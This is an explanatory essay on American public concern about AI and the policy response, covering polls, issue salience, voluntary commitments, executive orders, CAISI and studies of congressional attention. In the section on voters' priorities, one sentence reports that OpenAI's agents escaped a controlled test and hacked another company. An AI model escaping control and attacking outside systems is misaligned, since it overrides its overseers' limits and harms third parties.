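# Public concern about AI and the policy response

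## The steps between public worry and government action

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is the unease people report about what the technology may do to them and their societies. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, reviewed surveys from the United States and Britain and found more concern than optimism in both countries, along with broad support for regulation. Governments have reacted with hearings, negotiated promises, presidential orders and, in some places, laws. The United States has relied on promises from AI companies, which the White House obtained in July 2023 and again in September 2026, when Congress was still at an impasse over a federal law (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, 2026).

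It is hard to establish how much of this policy the public brought about. Several stages lie between worry expressed in surveys and a rule that companies must obey, and an issue can stall at any of them.

### Opinion, salience, agenda and action

Public opinion is what people say they want or fear. Researchers usually measure it by surveying a representative sample. A person can think AI is useful, feel uneasy about it and use it every day, and Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that thoughts, feelings and behaviour do not translate directly into one another. People can also favour a general direction without settling on a policy. In September 2023, 60% of British respondents thought their government was doing too little to regulate AI. Yet in another survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 68% of British adults had little or no confidence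 in the government's ability to regulate it effectively.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, above all when they vote. Pollsters commonly gauge it by asking respondents to name the most important problem facing the country. The answers need care, because they mix two things: how important an issue is to someone, and how badly things are going on it. The political scientist Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, separated the two with a simple model. Each voter gives every issue a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The size of the problem is the distance between what the voter wants and what the government does or brings about. Then

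importance as a problem = weight × distance,

and the voter names whichever issue has the largest product.

Suppose a voter puts a weight of 0.6 on the economy and 0.1 on AI, and the economy is 1 unit away from what she wants while AI policy is 4 units away. Multiplying weight by distance gives 0.6 for the economy and 0.4 for AI, so she names the economy, even though the government is further from her wishes on AI. If the economy then recovers and its distance falls to 0.5, its product drops to 0.3 and she names AI instead. A pollster would record a rise in the salience of AI, although she cares about it as much as before. Wlezien found a similar effect in American data from 1973 to 2000, in which mentions of the economy rose when economic indicators worsened.

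Differences in salience help explain why popular measures fail. Polls in the United States show majority support for gun control, but as the political science site Good Authority notes, a smaller group of opponents makes the issue central to its politics. Members of such groups, which political scientists call issue publics, are more likely to turn out, give money and vote on that one issue, so a legislator may have more to fear from them than from a mildly favourable majority. A majority that wants AI regulated would likewise put little pressure on legislators if its members voted on other issues, such as food prices.

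The political agenda is the short list of problems that officials are seriously working on at a given time, a definition that follows the political scientist John Kingdon (quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting*). A problem can be familiar for years without being on the list. For example, the EU took up the problem of overweight only in 2005, although its effects on health had been apparent long before (*Agenda-setting*, a textbook chapter on the European Union). Officials must attend to a problem before they can act on it, but attention doesn't guarantee action. Governments put some policies on the agenda and then never adopt them, which Signé (2026) treats as a separate puzzle in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*.

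The last stage is what officials do, and the key concept here is responsiveness, the degree to which policy changes because public opinion has changed. If a legislature passes a rule its members have always favoured, in a year when voters happen to favour it too, the policy matches public opinion but is not a response to it. *The Quality of Democracy*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes responsiveness as a chain that runs from citizens' preferences through elections to policymaking. The chain can break at any link, for instance when somebody controls what voters learn or when corruption enters policymaking.

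### The American institutions

The president runs the federal executive branch and its agencies, and signs or vetoes bills. Congress writes federal statutes, and both chambers must agree on the text. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so a minority can usually block one. The 50 states have their own legislatures and can regulate companies that do business there. Congress can override state laws with federal law, which is called preemption. According to Duball, attempts in Congress to preempt state AI rules had not stopped state legislatures from working on AI bills by September 2026, though the states were concentrating on narrower matters such as chatbots and automated decisions.

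The federal government's technical centre for AI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the change as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". By October 2026 the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

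The newest name follows President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Trump uses the word for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), though it typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

Under each name the centre has tested models and given advice. It evaluates systems, including Chinese ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and publishes draft guidance for comment. It works with American developers by consent. SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy, lists voluntary standards and voluntary agreements among the centre's tasks. The centre reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under its first name, and NIST described the evaluations under those agreements as building on the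 2023 promises. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. None of these tasks gives it the power to keep a model off the market. It is also not independent of the president. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

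### From a speech to a statute

Policy responses differ in legal force, which depends on how hard they are to undo and the penalties for breaking them. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Response | Who can create it | Who can undo it | What happens if someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech or hearing | Any official can give a speech; a legislative committee can call a hearing | The speaker can change position; a hearing leaves nothing to repeal | Nothing: it puts no new duty on companies |
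| Voluntary commitment | A company and a government, by agreement | The company can withdraw; a later government can let it lapse | No penalty of its own; possible legal action for deceiving consumers |
| Executive order | The president | The same or a later president; a court; Congress, if the order rests on power that Congress delegated | Officials answer to the president; companies face only the penalties that existing law allows |
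| Statute with penalties | Congress with the president's signature, or with two-thirds of each chamber over a veto; a state legislature, usually with the governor | The legislature, by a new statute; a court; for a state law, also Congress, by preemption | Fines, lawsuits or court orders, as the statute provides |

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to a government, with no penalty of its own for breaking it. The 2023 commitments fit that definition. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no enforcement or compliance mechanism in them (*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023).

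However, federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can treat a broken public promise as deception. Another law firm's commentary, Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, made this argument within days of the White House announcement. It cited the numerous cases the FTC had brought against companies that falsely claimed to comply with two programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Vague wording does not fully protect a company, because the FTC considers the overall impression a statement makes on a reasonable consumer. State authorities have nearly identical powers.

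The FTC still claims this authority over AI companies. Holland & Knight (2026), also a law firm, describes a policy statement the agency proposed in July 2026 on companies that distort their systems' outputs to achieve undisclosed objectives. But deception law only punishes misleading the public, so a company can make an unsafe product without violating it. A company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it would probably be hard to pursue, and a promise to "prioritize" something is so vague that few actions would clearly break it.

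A president can issue an executive order without anyone else's agreement, which makes orders quick to issue and easy to reverse. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress, that an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. A later president can generally revoke it. In one example from the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, George W. Bush revoked an order of Bill Clinton's in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. Orders mostly direct government officials, and even they may not all comply. In December 2026, Giella found that some agencies still wrote "AI".

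Statutes take the longest to obtain, and the obstacles to passing them also make them hard to repeal. Penalties matter as much as legal form. A statute may change less than a promise that a company takes seriously if the fines are tiny relative to the company's revenue or the agency in charge lacks the staff to impose them. Britain and the European Union have a similar range of responses but different political hurdles. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the statutes it wants, and an EU regulation applies directly in every member state.

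### Three ways for worry and policy to move together

If worry about AI rises and a government then acts, the worry may not have caused the action. Page (1994), in *Democratic Responsiveness?*, warned against concluding that the public got its way from agreement between polls and policy alone. Opinion may influence policy, leaders may decide first and the public then come to agree with them, or events or some other outside force may influence both.

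An invented example shows the difficulty. Companies in one country begin delivering parcels by drone. In March, 40% of adults want the law to require a licence for each operator, and by September 65% do. In December, parliament passes a licensing law.

- **Opinion drives policy.** People grow tired of the noise and complain to their representatives. Members with narrow majorities, who had planned to vote against licences, change sides.
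- **Leaders drive opinion.** The prime minister settled on licences in April, for reasons of her own, and spent the summer making speeches for them. Her supporters came round, and the September poll measures her success.
- **Events drive both.** In June a drone falls on a school. Parents and ministers see the same pictures, and each group would have wanted the law whatever the other thought.

The polls and the law are the same in every version. To tell the versions apart, an investigator would need to know when the prime minister decided, whether the shift began among her own supporters, and whether members in danger of losing their seats changed position more than members in safe ones. Even then, more than one version could be partly true. The accident might put drones on the agenda, a speech might turn alarm into a demand for licences specifically, and the polls might persuade the last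 few hesitant members.

In surveys cited by Dreksler and colleagues, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT shortly before the first survey, and the White House announced the first companies' promises on July 21, 2023, between the two. The surveys alone don't show whether worry prompted the promises, publicity about the promises increased the worry, or the technology alarmed everybody at once. Research over longer periods gives some reason to think that public opinion affects policy. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro concluded from American data for 1935 to 1979 that opinion is often a proximate cause of policy, but evidence about AI is needed to tell whether this holds for AI.

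### Main dates, 2022 to December 2026

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **July–October 2023:** Seven companies make the 2023 commitments; President Biden signs an AI order.
- **August 2024:** The EU's AI Act, a binding law with fines, enters into force.
- **January–June 2025:** President Trump revokes Biden's order; the AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- **September 2025:** California enacts a transparency law for developers of the most capable models.
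- **May 2026:** CAISI signs testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **September 29, 2026:** Six companies sign the 2026 accord at the White House.
- **October–December 2026:** CAISSI takes its new name; agencies adopt "super intelligence" unevenly.

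## What people fear about AI and how much it affects their votes

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults held this view in a late September 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC), while 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI is moving too fast (76% compared with 54%).

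Other pollsters asked about regulation directly. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI. Most registered voters in that poll also thought the Trump administration (57%) and Congress (54%) were not taking the risks seriously enough. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports a similar result from the same month. In that poll, 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 56% among independents.

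Poll results can depend heavily on who answers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) therefore compares only surveys that recruited people at random, and leaves out polls of online panels that anyone can join. In one poll of such an open panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. In all five surveys that Roser kept, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. The table below includes two of the five and other recent polls, one of them from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

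| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | Feb. 17–Mar. 20 | 1,330 adult citizens | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |
| Quinnipiac | Mar. 19–23 | 1,397 adults | Whether AI will do more harm or good in daily life | 55% harm, 34% good |
| Pew | June 22–28 | 3,488 adults | Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 37% equally, 9% more excited |
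| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to Sept. 20 | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or silent |
| AP-NORC | Sept. 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to Oct. 5 | Registered voters | Stricter government regulation of AI | 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in favour |
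| Navigator | Early October | National sample | More or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less |

People in many other countries are more positive about AI. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about it in 34 of the 37 countries it polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

### How worry has changed since 2022

Pew has the longest regular American survey series on attitudes to AI, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the results down by age. The first three columns of figures cover all adults. The last two give the share in each age group who feel more concerned than excited.

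| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | Concerned, ages 18–29 | Concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the increase came in the months after ChatGPT's release. Since 2023 the overall figure has barely moved, but concern has risen 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in 2021 and 2023, and the two were level in 2025, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2026 more Democrats than Republicans were mainly concerned, by 56% to 49%.

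Some other measures worsened after 2024. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026)). It was 53% that September. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who think AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39% between August and September 2026, but the margin of error was 3 points, so chance could account for the change.

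### Jobs, misuse and human survival

Job loss is the most common fear about AI that pollsters have measured. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. Fewer said the same of foreign competition for jobs (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). Pew found that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expect more.

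People worry less about their own work. In Annenberg's survey, 41% of employed respondents were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults, about half worried that AI could put someone in their household out of work; 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were worried (The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026)). Dreksler and colleagues found the same gap between general and personal worry in 2023 surveys in Britain and the United States.

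Many people also fear for human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters worried that AI might get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

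Roser reads the Quinnipiac result as showing that 73% believe there is a risk of extinction, which is fair if "risk" means any chance at all. But the question measures how concerned people are about the possibility, not how likely they think it is. Somebody who puts the odds at one in a hundred could reasonably be very concerned. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

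Pollsters get a better idea of which worries are most pressing by making people choose. A majority of Navigator's respondents were concerned about every danger on its list, so the pollster asked for their top two:

- **Safety and security**, which covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity: 44%.
- **The economy**, which covered job losses, a stock market bubble and a possible crash: 35%.
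- **Society**, which covered fake content, dependence on AI and students who fail to develop skills: 35%.

Safety ranked ahead of jobs here, although jobs had the higher figure when people could object to everything that worried them. Each category combines different fears. The 44% includes both people afraid of phone scams and people afraid of extinction, and the results don't separate them. Misinformation and harm to children's education also share a category, so the poll doesn't show how much each contributes. People who use AI regularly can also worry about children. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who prepares assignments with AI and says children and teenagers need protection.

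Strong concern about AI is less evenly spread across the parties than general unease. In a September poll by YouGov and *The Economist*, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)). Many Republicans who want stricter rules evidently do not consider the risks very serious.

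### Who wants regulation

Support for regulation rises with pessimism. Among people who told Annenberg that AI's impact on the country would be very negative, 83% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. The figure was 57% among those who expected equally good and bad effects, and 43% among the small group who expected a very positive impact. Fear explains much of the demand for regulation, but many optimists also want it. In Navigator's poll, 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who love AI wanted more regulation.

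*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock et al., 2025) analysed the 2023 round of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults. People who perceived more risk from AI were more likely to support regulating it, as were people who trusted the government more. Those who trusted AI companies were less likely to support regulation.

The size of the American majority is surprising, because only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. That was the lowest figure for any country in a comparison in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), where the average was 54%. Part of the explanation is that people trust the companies even less. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many would also prefer somebody else to regulate AI. When Navigator asked respondents to pick the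 three bodies they most trusted with the job, 48% included independent experts from outside government and industry, a third included a new federal agency, and 21% included the companies themselves. Similarly, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents favoured making developers meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed them down.

### How wording moves the numbers

Offering a middle answer in a poll reduces the share of people who are positive about AI more than the share who are negative. Pew offers "equally concerned and excited", and 9% of respondents say they are more excited while 52% are more concerned. Quinnipiac's question on harm and good has no middle option, and 34% choose good while 55% choose harm. Many people who lean towards AI when pressed seem to take the middle answer if they can. The choice of emotion also makes a difference. Navigator offered a middle answer too, but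 27% of its respondents were more hopeful than anxious, so people apparently find it easier to be hopeful about AI than excited about it.

Questions on regulation vary even more:

- 91% told Quinnipiac it was very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI.
- 65% told Annenberg that the government had done too little.
- 41% feared that federal regulation would not go far enough, in a 2025 survey reported by Stanford HAI. Another 27% feared it would go too far, and about a third were unsure.

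These results are consistent with one another. Almost anyone can favour guardrails, because the word doesn't specify a policy. People need some idea of what the government has done to say it has done too little, and they need to know even more to predict future federal rules. Many say they don't know when pollsters offer that option.

Polls that offer only the two parties as answers can make voters seem more decided about AI than they are. In April 2026, 51% of voters said Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans (Fox News (2026)). AP-NORC also let people say they trusted both parties equally or neither, and 39% chose neither, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

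Pollsters with a stake in the outcome can choose wording that helps their side. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, often polls voters about AI. In its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), 55% of voters in close Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks, while 19% were more excited about its growth. The institute also polled Californians in 2024 about Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a state bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed.

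One poll that August described the bill as a law that would require developers of advanced AI to "conduct safety tests" and make them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. About 70% of respondents supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, told respondents in its own poll about a new state agency and small startups facing fines of tens of millions of dollars for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats", and warned that companies might leave and take jobs with them. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

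The Chamber's description was more misleading than the institute's, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small startups could afford. But the institute's wording favoured the bill, since it mentioned what the bill was meant to prevent and left out what compliance might cost. Few respondents would have known the bill well enough to correct either description, so they were judging the wording they were given. The same person could sincerely support safety tests in one poll and oppose bureaucratic interference in the other.

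### Shallow opinions or settled ones

The SB 1047 polls are good evidence that opinion on AI is shallow. Answers differed by some 40 points between two descriptions of the same bill, which suggests that many people form their answer on the spot. Most had never used a chatbot before the end of 2022, so they have had little time to form a firmer opinion. Dreksler and colleagues found that many people held mixed or inconsistent views, and that simple changes in terminology could change their answers greatly. News may also affect opinion. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown (Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Some of the 55% who favoured a slowdown may have been repeating what they had just heard.

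However, polls that ask general questions about AI agree closely, and answers made up on the spot would be expected to vary more. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good. At almost the same time, 57% of the 1,000 registered voters in an NBC News poll said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34% said the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). Polls also agree on the pace of AI use. In a Fox News poll, six in ten voters said it was moving too quickly and 6% too slowly, close to AP-NORC's 64% and 8%. Concern in the Pew series has stayed between 50% and 52% for four years. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits, with trends similar to those in their 2022 report.

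Support for regulation also crosses party lines in polls by organisations with different political sympathies. The nonpartisan Annenberg found that 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, and the progressive Navigator found that 61% of Republicans favoured more regulation.

People can change their minds without changing the national total. In the Pew series, the young and the middle-aged moved in opposite directions while the national figure stayed the same, and opposing changes within each group may also have cancelled out. Still, the agreement between pollsters is hard to explain if the answers are mostly noise. The general wish for more oversight looks real and fairly durable. Support for any particular bill is much less firm, and a well-funded opponent could probably reduce it by describing the bill differently.

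### AI among voters' priorities

In October 2026, Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, and 21% included AI. In the same survey, 66% wanted more regulation of AI. Even if everyone who chose AI also wanted more regulation, at least 45% of respondents, or about two-thirds of those who wanted more regulation, left AI out of their top five.

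The share who would put AI first must be smaller than 21%, unless everyone who listed it among their five issues would rank it first. Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem is a stricter test. In February 2026 the most common answers were government and political leadership, at 29%, and immigration, at 20% (*Government, immigration top Americans' concerns* (2026)). The economy in general followed at 11%.

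A September poll of 1,502 registered voters put AI last of 13 issues they said they cared about. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that the poll was paid for by a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whose failed campaign for Congress had made him a leading target of the AI industry. The result is more credible because Bores's group had no reason to make the issue look unimportant.

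However, the share of respondents who put AI in Navigator's top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue gained as much that year, and by October AI was level with crime and taxes. Far more people still chose healthcare (41%), jobs and the economy (44%) or rising prices (61%). The faster rise after August followed months of alarming news. OpenAI disclosed over the summer that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and in September an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger AI posed to humanity. As in Wlezien's model, such news could raise AI's ranking without making voters care more about it, and the ranking could fall again once the news improved.

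The rankings may also understate AI's influence. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. In a survey like Navigator's, a voter with that worry might well choose "jobs and the economy" rather than AI.

Concern about AI looks greater in polls that ask about AI alone. In May 2026, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara (2026), *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In another poll, 81% thought it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection (Harbath, *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*). But respondents can call many issues urgent, and when they choose a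 candidate they have to weigh AI against everything else that matters to them.

A legislator could safely go against two-thirds of the voters if few of them would change their vote over the issue. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters who divide as Navigator's respondents did, so that 66,000 want more AI regulation and 12,000 want less. Suppose also that one in 50 supporters of regulation and one in five opponents would change their vote over it. A legislator who votes for regulation then loses 2,400 votes, while one who votes against it loses 1,320, so siding with the minority is safer. If 3.6% of supporters would switch, the two losses are equal, and at 5% a legislator who votes against regulation loses 3,300 votes. No poll has established the real proportions, and money from industry or campaign groups could shift them in either direction.

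Voters who care about AI also need a candidate they prefer on the issue. A third of Republicans in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, but that only hurts the party if they expect better from Democrats. Only about half of the people in each party told AP-NORC that their own side was better equipped to handle AI. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the defeated 2024 Democratic candidate, would have done better or worse than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", the largest such share for any of the eight. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who works on the survey, thinks either party could benefit if it convinces the public that its approach is right.

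## How public concern reaches politicians

Members of Congress were tweeting about AI years before ChatGPT, when probably few voters cared much about it. An issue can evidently reach politicians without deciding elections. John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* gives the best-known account of how this happens. His theory, the multiple streams framework, deals with problems that people can think about in more than one way, according to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis. AI is such a problem, since some people see it mainly as a threat to jobs and others as a security risk or a source of growth.

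### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix, often because of an accident, a worsening statistic or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists such as civil servants, academics and think-tank staff work out proposals, and the ones that survive tend to be workable, affordable and consistent with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from organised groups and the national mood.

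Occasionally, an event or a change of government lets someone link a problem, a policy proposal and favorable political conditions. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window. The person who links them is a policy entrepreneur, who may be a legislator, lobbyist, campaigner or researcher.

Suppose that, in the invented case of the delivery drones, an aviation official had drafted a licensing scheme two years before the drone fell on the school, and nobody had read it. After the crash, people see the drones as a danger rather than a nuisance. An election is approaching, and a member of parliament who has long wanted licences puts the old draft forward within a week. If there had been no draft, attention might have moved to something else before anyone could write one.

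In this account, public concern is part of the national mood and also helps to get a condition recognised as a problem, but it doesn't supply the proposal. If the public broadly wants AI regulated but has no firm view of any particular bill, the choice of bill falls to whoever has one ready.

Signé reviews later research that qualified the theory. Thomas Birkland found in 1998 that a crisis doesn't automatically open a window. Much depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, whether the cause of the harm is clear and whether organised groups are ready to take advantage of the crisis. In 2015, Nicole Herweg and colleagues divided the window into two. In the first, a problem and a proposal come together on the agenda. In the second, politicians decide whether to adopt the proposal, and vetoes and party numbers matter. Advocates who fail in one institution can also try another,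 for example by taking a bill that has stalled in Congress to a state legislature.

Critics have long complained that the framework is too flexible to test, because a historian can find an event, a proposal and a favourable mood after almost any new law. It is more useful for showing where to look. Schiff (2023) used it this way in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* to study 63 strategic documents about AI that the US government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. Statements about ethics were common, but the officials who wrote the documents seldom turned these into specific proposals. They did so more often for privacy than for inequality, perhaps because privacy seems to have technical fixes. Almost all the documents called for public participation, but most of the concrete recommendations on whom to consult named experts from industry or government.

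Public concern about AI might reach officials when they notice people talking about it, hear from organised groups, or ask the public for comments.

### Whether Congress follows public attention

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) is the most direct test of the first route. Schiff collected public tweets with the hashtag #AI, tweets about AI by members of Congress, and *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from January 2017 to December 2019. He sorted them by issue frame, meaning the side of the subject that a message stresses. The innovation frame covers productivity, growth and new business, the ethics frame covers matters such as bias, inequality, human rights and safety, and the competition frame is about losing an AI contest to China.

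| Source | All on AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 925,642 | 242,804 | 189,640 |
| Congressional tweets | 1,477 | 417 | 413 | 187 |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 5,170 | 3,921 | 3,957 |

Schiff assigned frames by keyword, so a message could fall under several frames or none. Newspaper articles score high on all three partly because they are long and so more likely to contain a keyword. The gap between Congress and the public is more informative. Ethics appeared in 28% of congressional tweets on AI but only 5% of public ones. Over the three years, its share rose from almost nothing to about half in Congress, but only from 5–6% to 8% among the public. Members of Congress must have got much of their interest in AI ethics from sources other than people tweeting #AI.

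Schiff first compared public and congressional tweeting within the same week. The table below shows how many more tweets members of Congress sent when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a typical swing. The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong by chance if none existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Subject | Extra congressional tweets per week | Baseline per week | Increase | p-value |
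|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 1.49 | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 2.28 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

A similar rise in *New York Times* coverage was associated with 13.1% more congressional tweets about AI. A rise in congressional tweets was associated with only 2.4% more public tweets, which Schiff takes as a sign that influence ran mostly from the public to Congress.

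That inference is weak. If two things rise and fall in the same weeks, the correlation between them is the same whichever one the researcher treats as the cause. The percentages can differ because members sent so few tweets about AI that one or two more made a large proportional difference, while the public sent over 31,000 a week. The p-values for the two directions are almost identical (0.003 and 0.002), as one would expect if the comparison can't show which group leads.

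Vector autoregression is better suited to the question, because it uses the order of events. The method tests whether last week's public attention helps to predict this week's congressional attention, after allowing for Congress's own past. Schiff's version looked back two weeks. If C is congressional attention, P is public attention, N is newspaper attention and t is the current week, then

Cₜ = a + b₁Cₜ₋₁ + b₂Cₜ₋₂ + c₁Pₜ₋₁ + c₂Pₜ₋₂ + d₁Nₜ₋₁ + d₂Nₜ₋₂ + error.

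The *b* terms capture Congress's habits, since members who tweeted about AI last week may well do so again. The *c* terms capture what the public's past attention adds to the prediction. Suppose Congress's past tweets alone predict seven tweets this week, but weeks that follow a burst of public interest regularly bring eight or nine. The *c* terms will then differ from zero, and the researcher can say that the public leads Congress in the sense of moving first. The method simultaneously estimates similar equations for the public and the newspaper to test whether they follow Congress.

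On this test, the public led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, and Congress did not lead the public. The public's attention accounted for 9–10% of the variation in congressional attention to AI. That is a respectable share for a technical subject, but most of the variation came from other things, including Congress's own momentum. Schiff found no clear public lead on ethics or on competition with China.

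### How far the Twitter evidence goes

Signé takes the result on ethics to mean that digital platforms may let the public point to a problem without letting it choose which aspect policymakers address. Schiff suggests that legislators may listen only to messages they already agree with, or that the public may care more about innovation than about ethics.

There may be less to explain than either of them supposes. The same-week estimate for ethics is 13%, and its p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 18 points. The true figure could be zero, but it could also be 20%, the same as for innovation. Members of Congress posted about two tweets on ethics in a baseline week, which gave Schiff too little data to tell these possibilities apart. The study gives good reason to doubt the hypothesis he tested, that the public has special influence on ethics, but it is poor evidence that the public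 has no influence.

The positive result doesn't show that worry about AI reaches Congress either. Schiff counted how often people mentioned a subject, regardless of how they felt about it, and the innovation frame is mostly about AI's economic promise. People who tweet with #AI are also an unusual group. Schiff thinks their interest in innovation reflects who they are, and many of the worried adults in recent polls have probably never used the hashtag.

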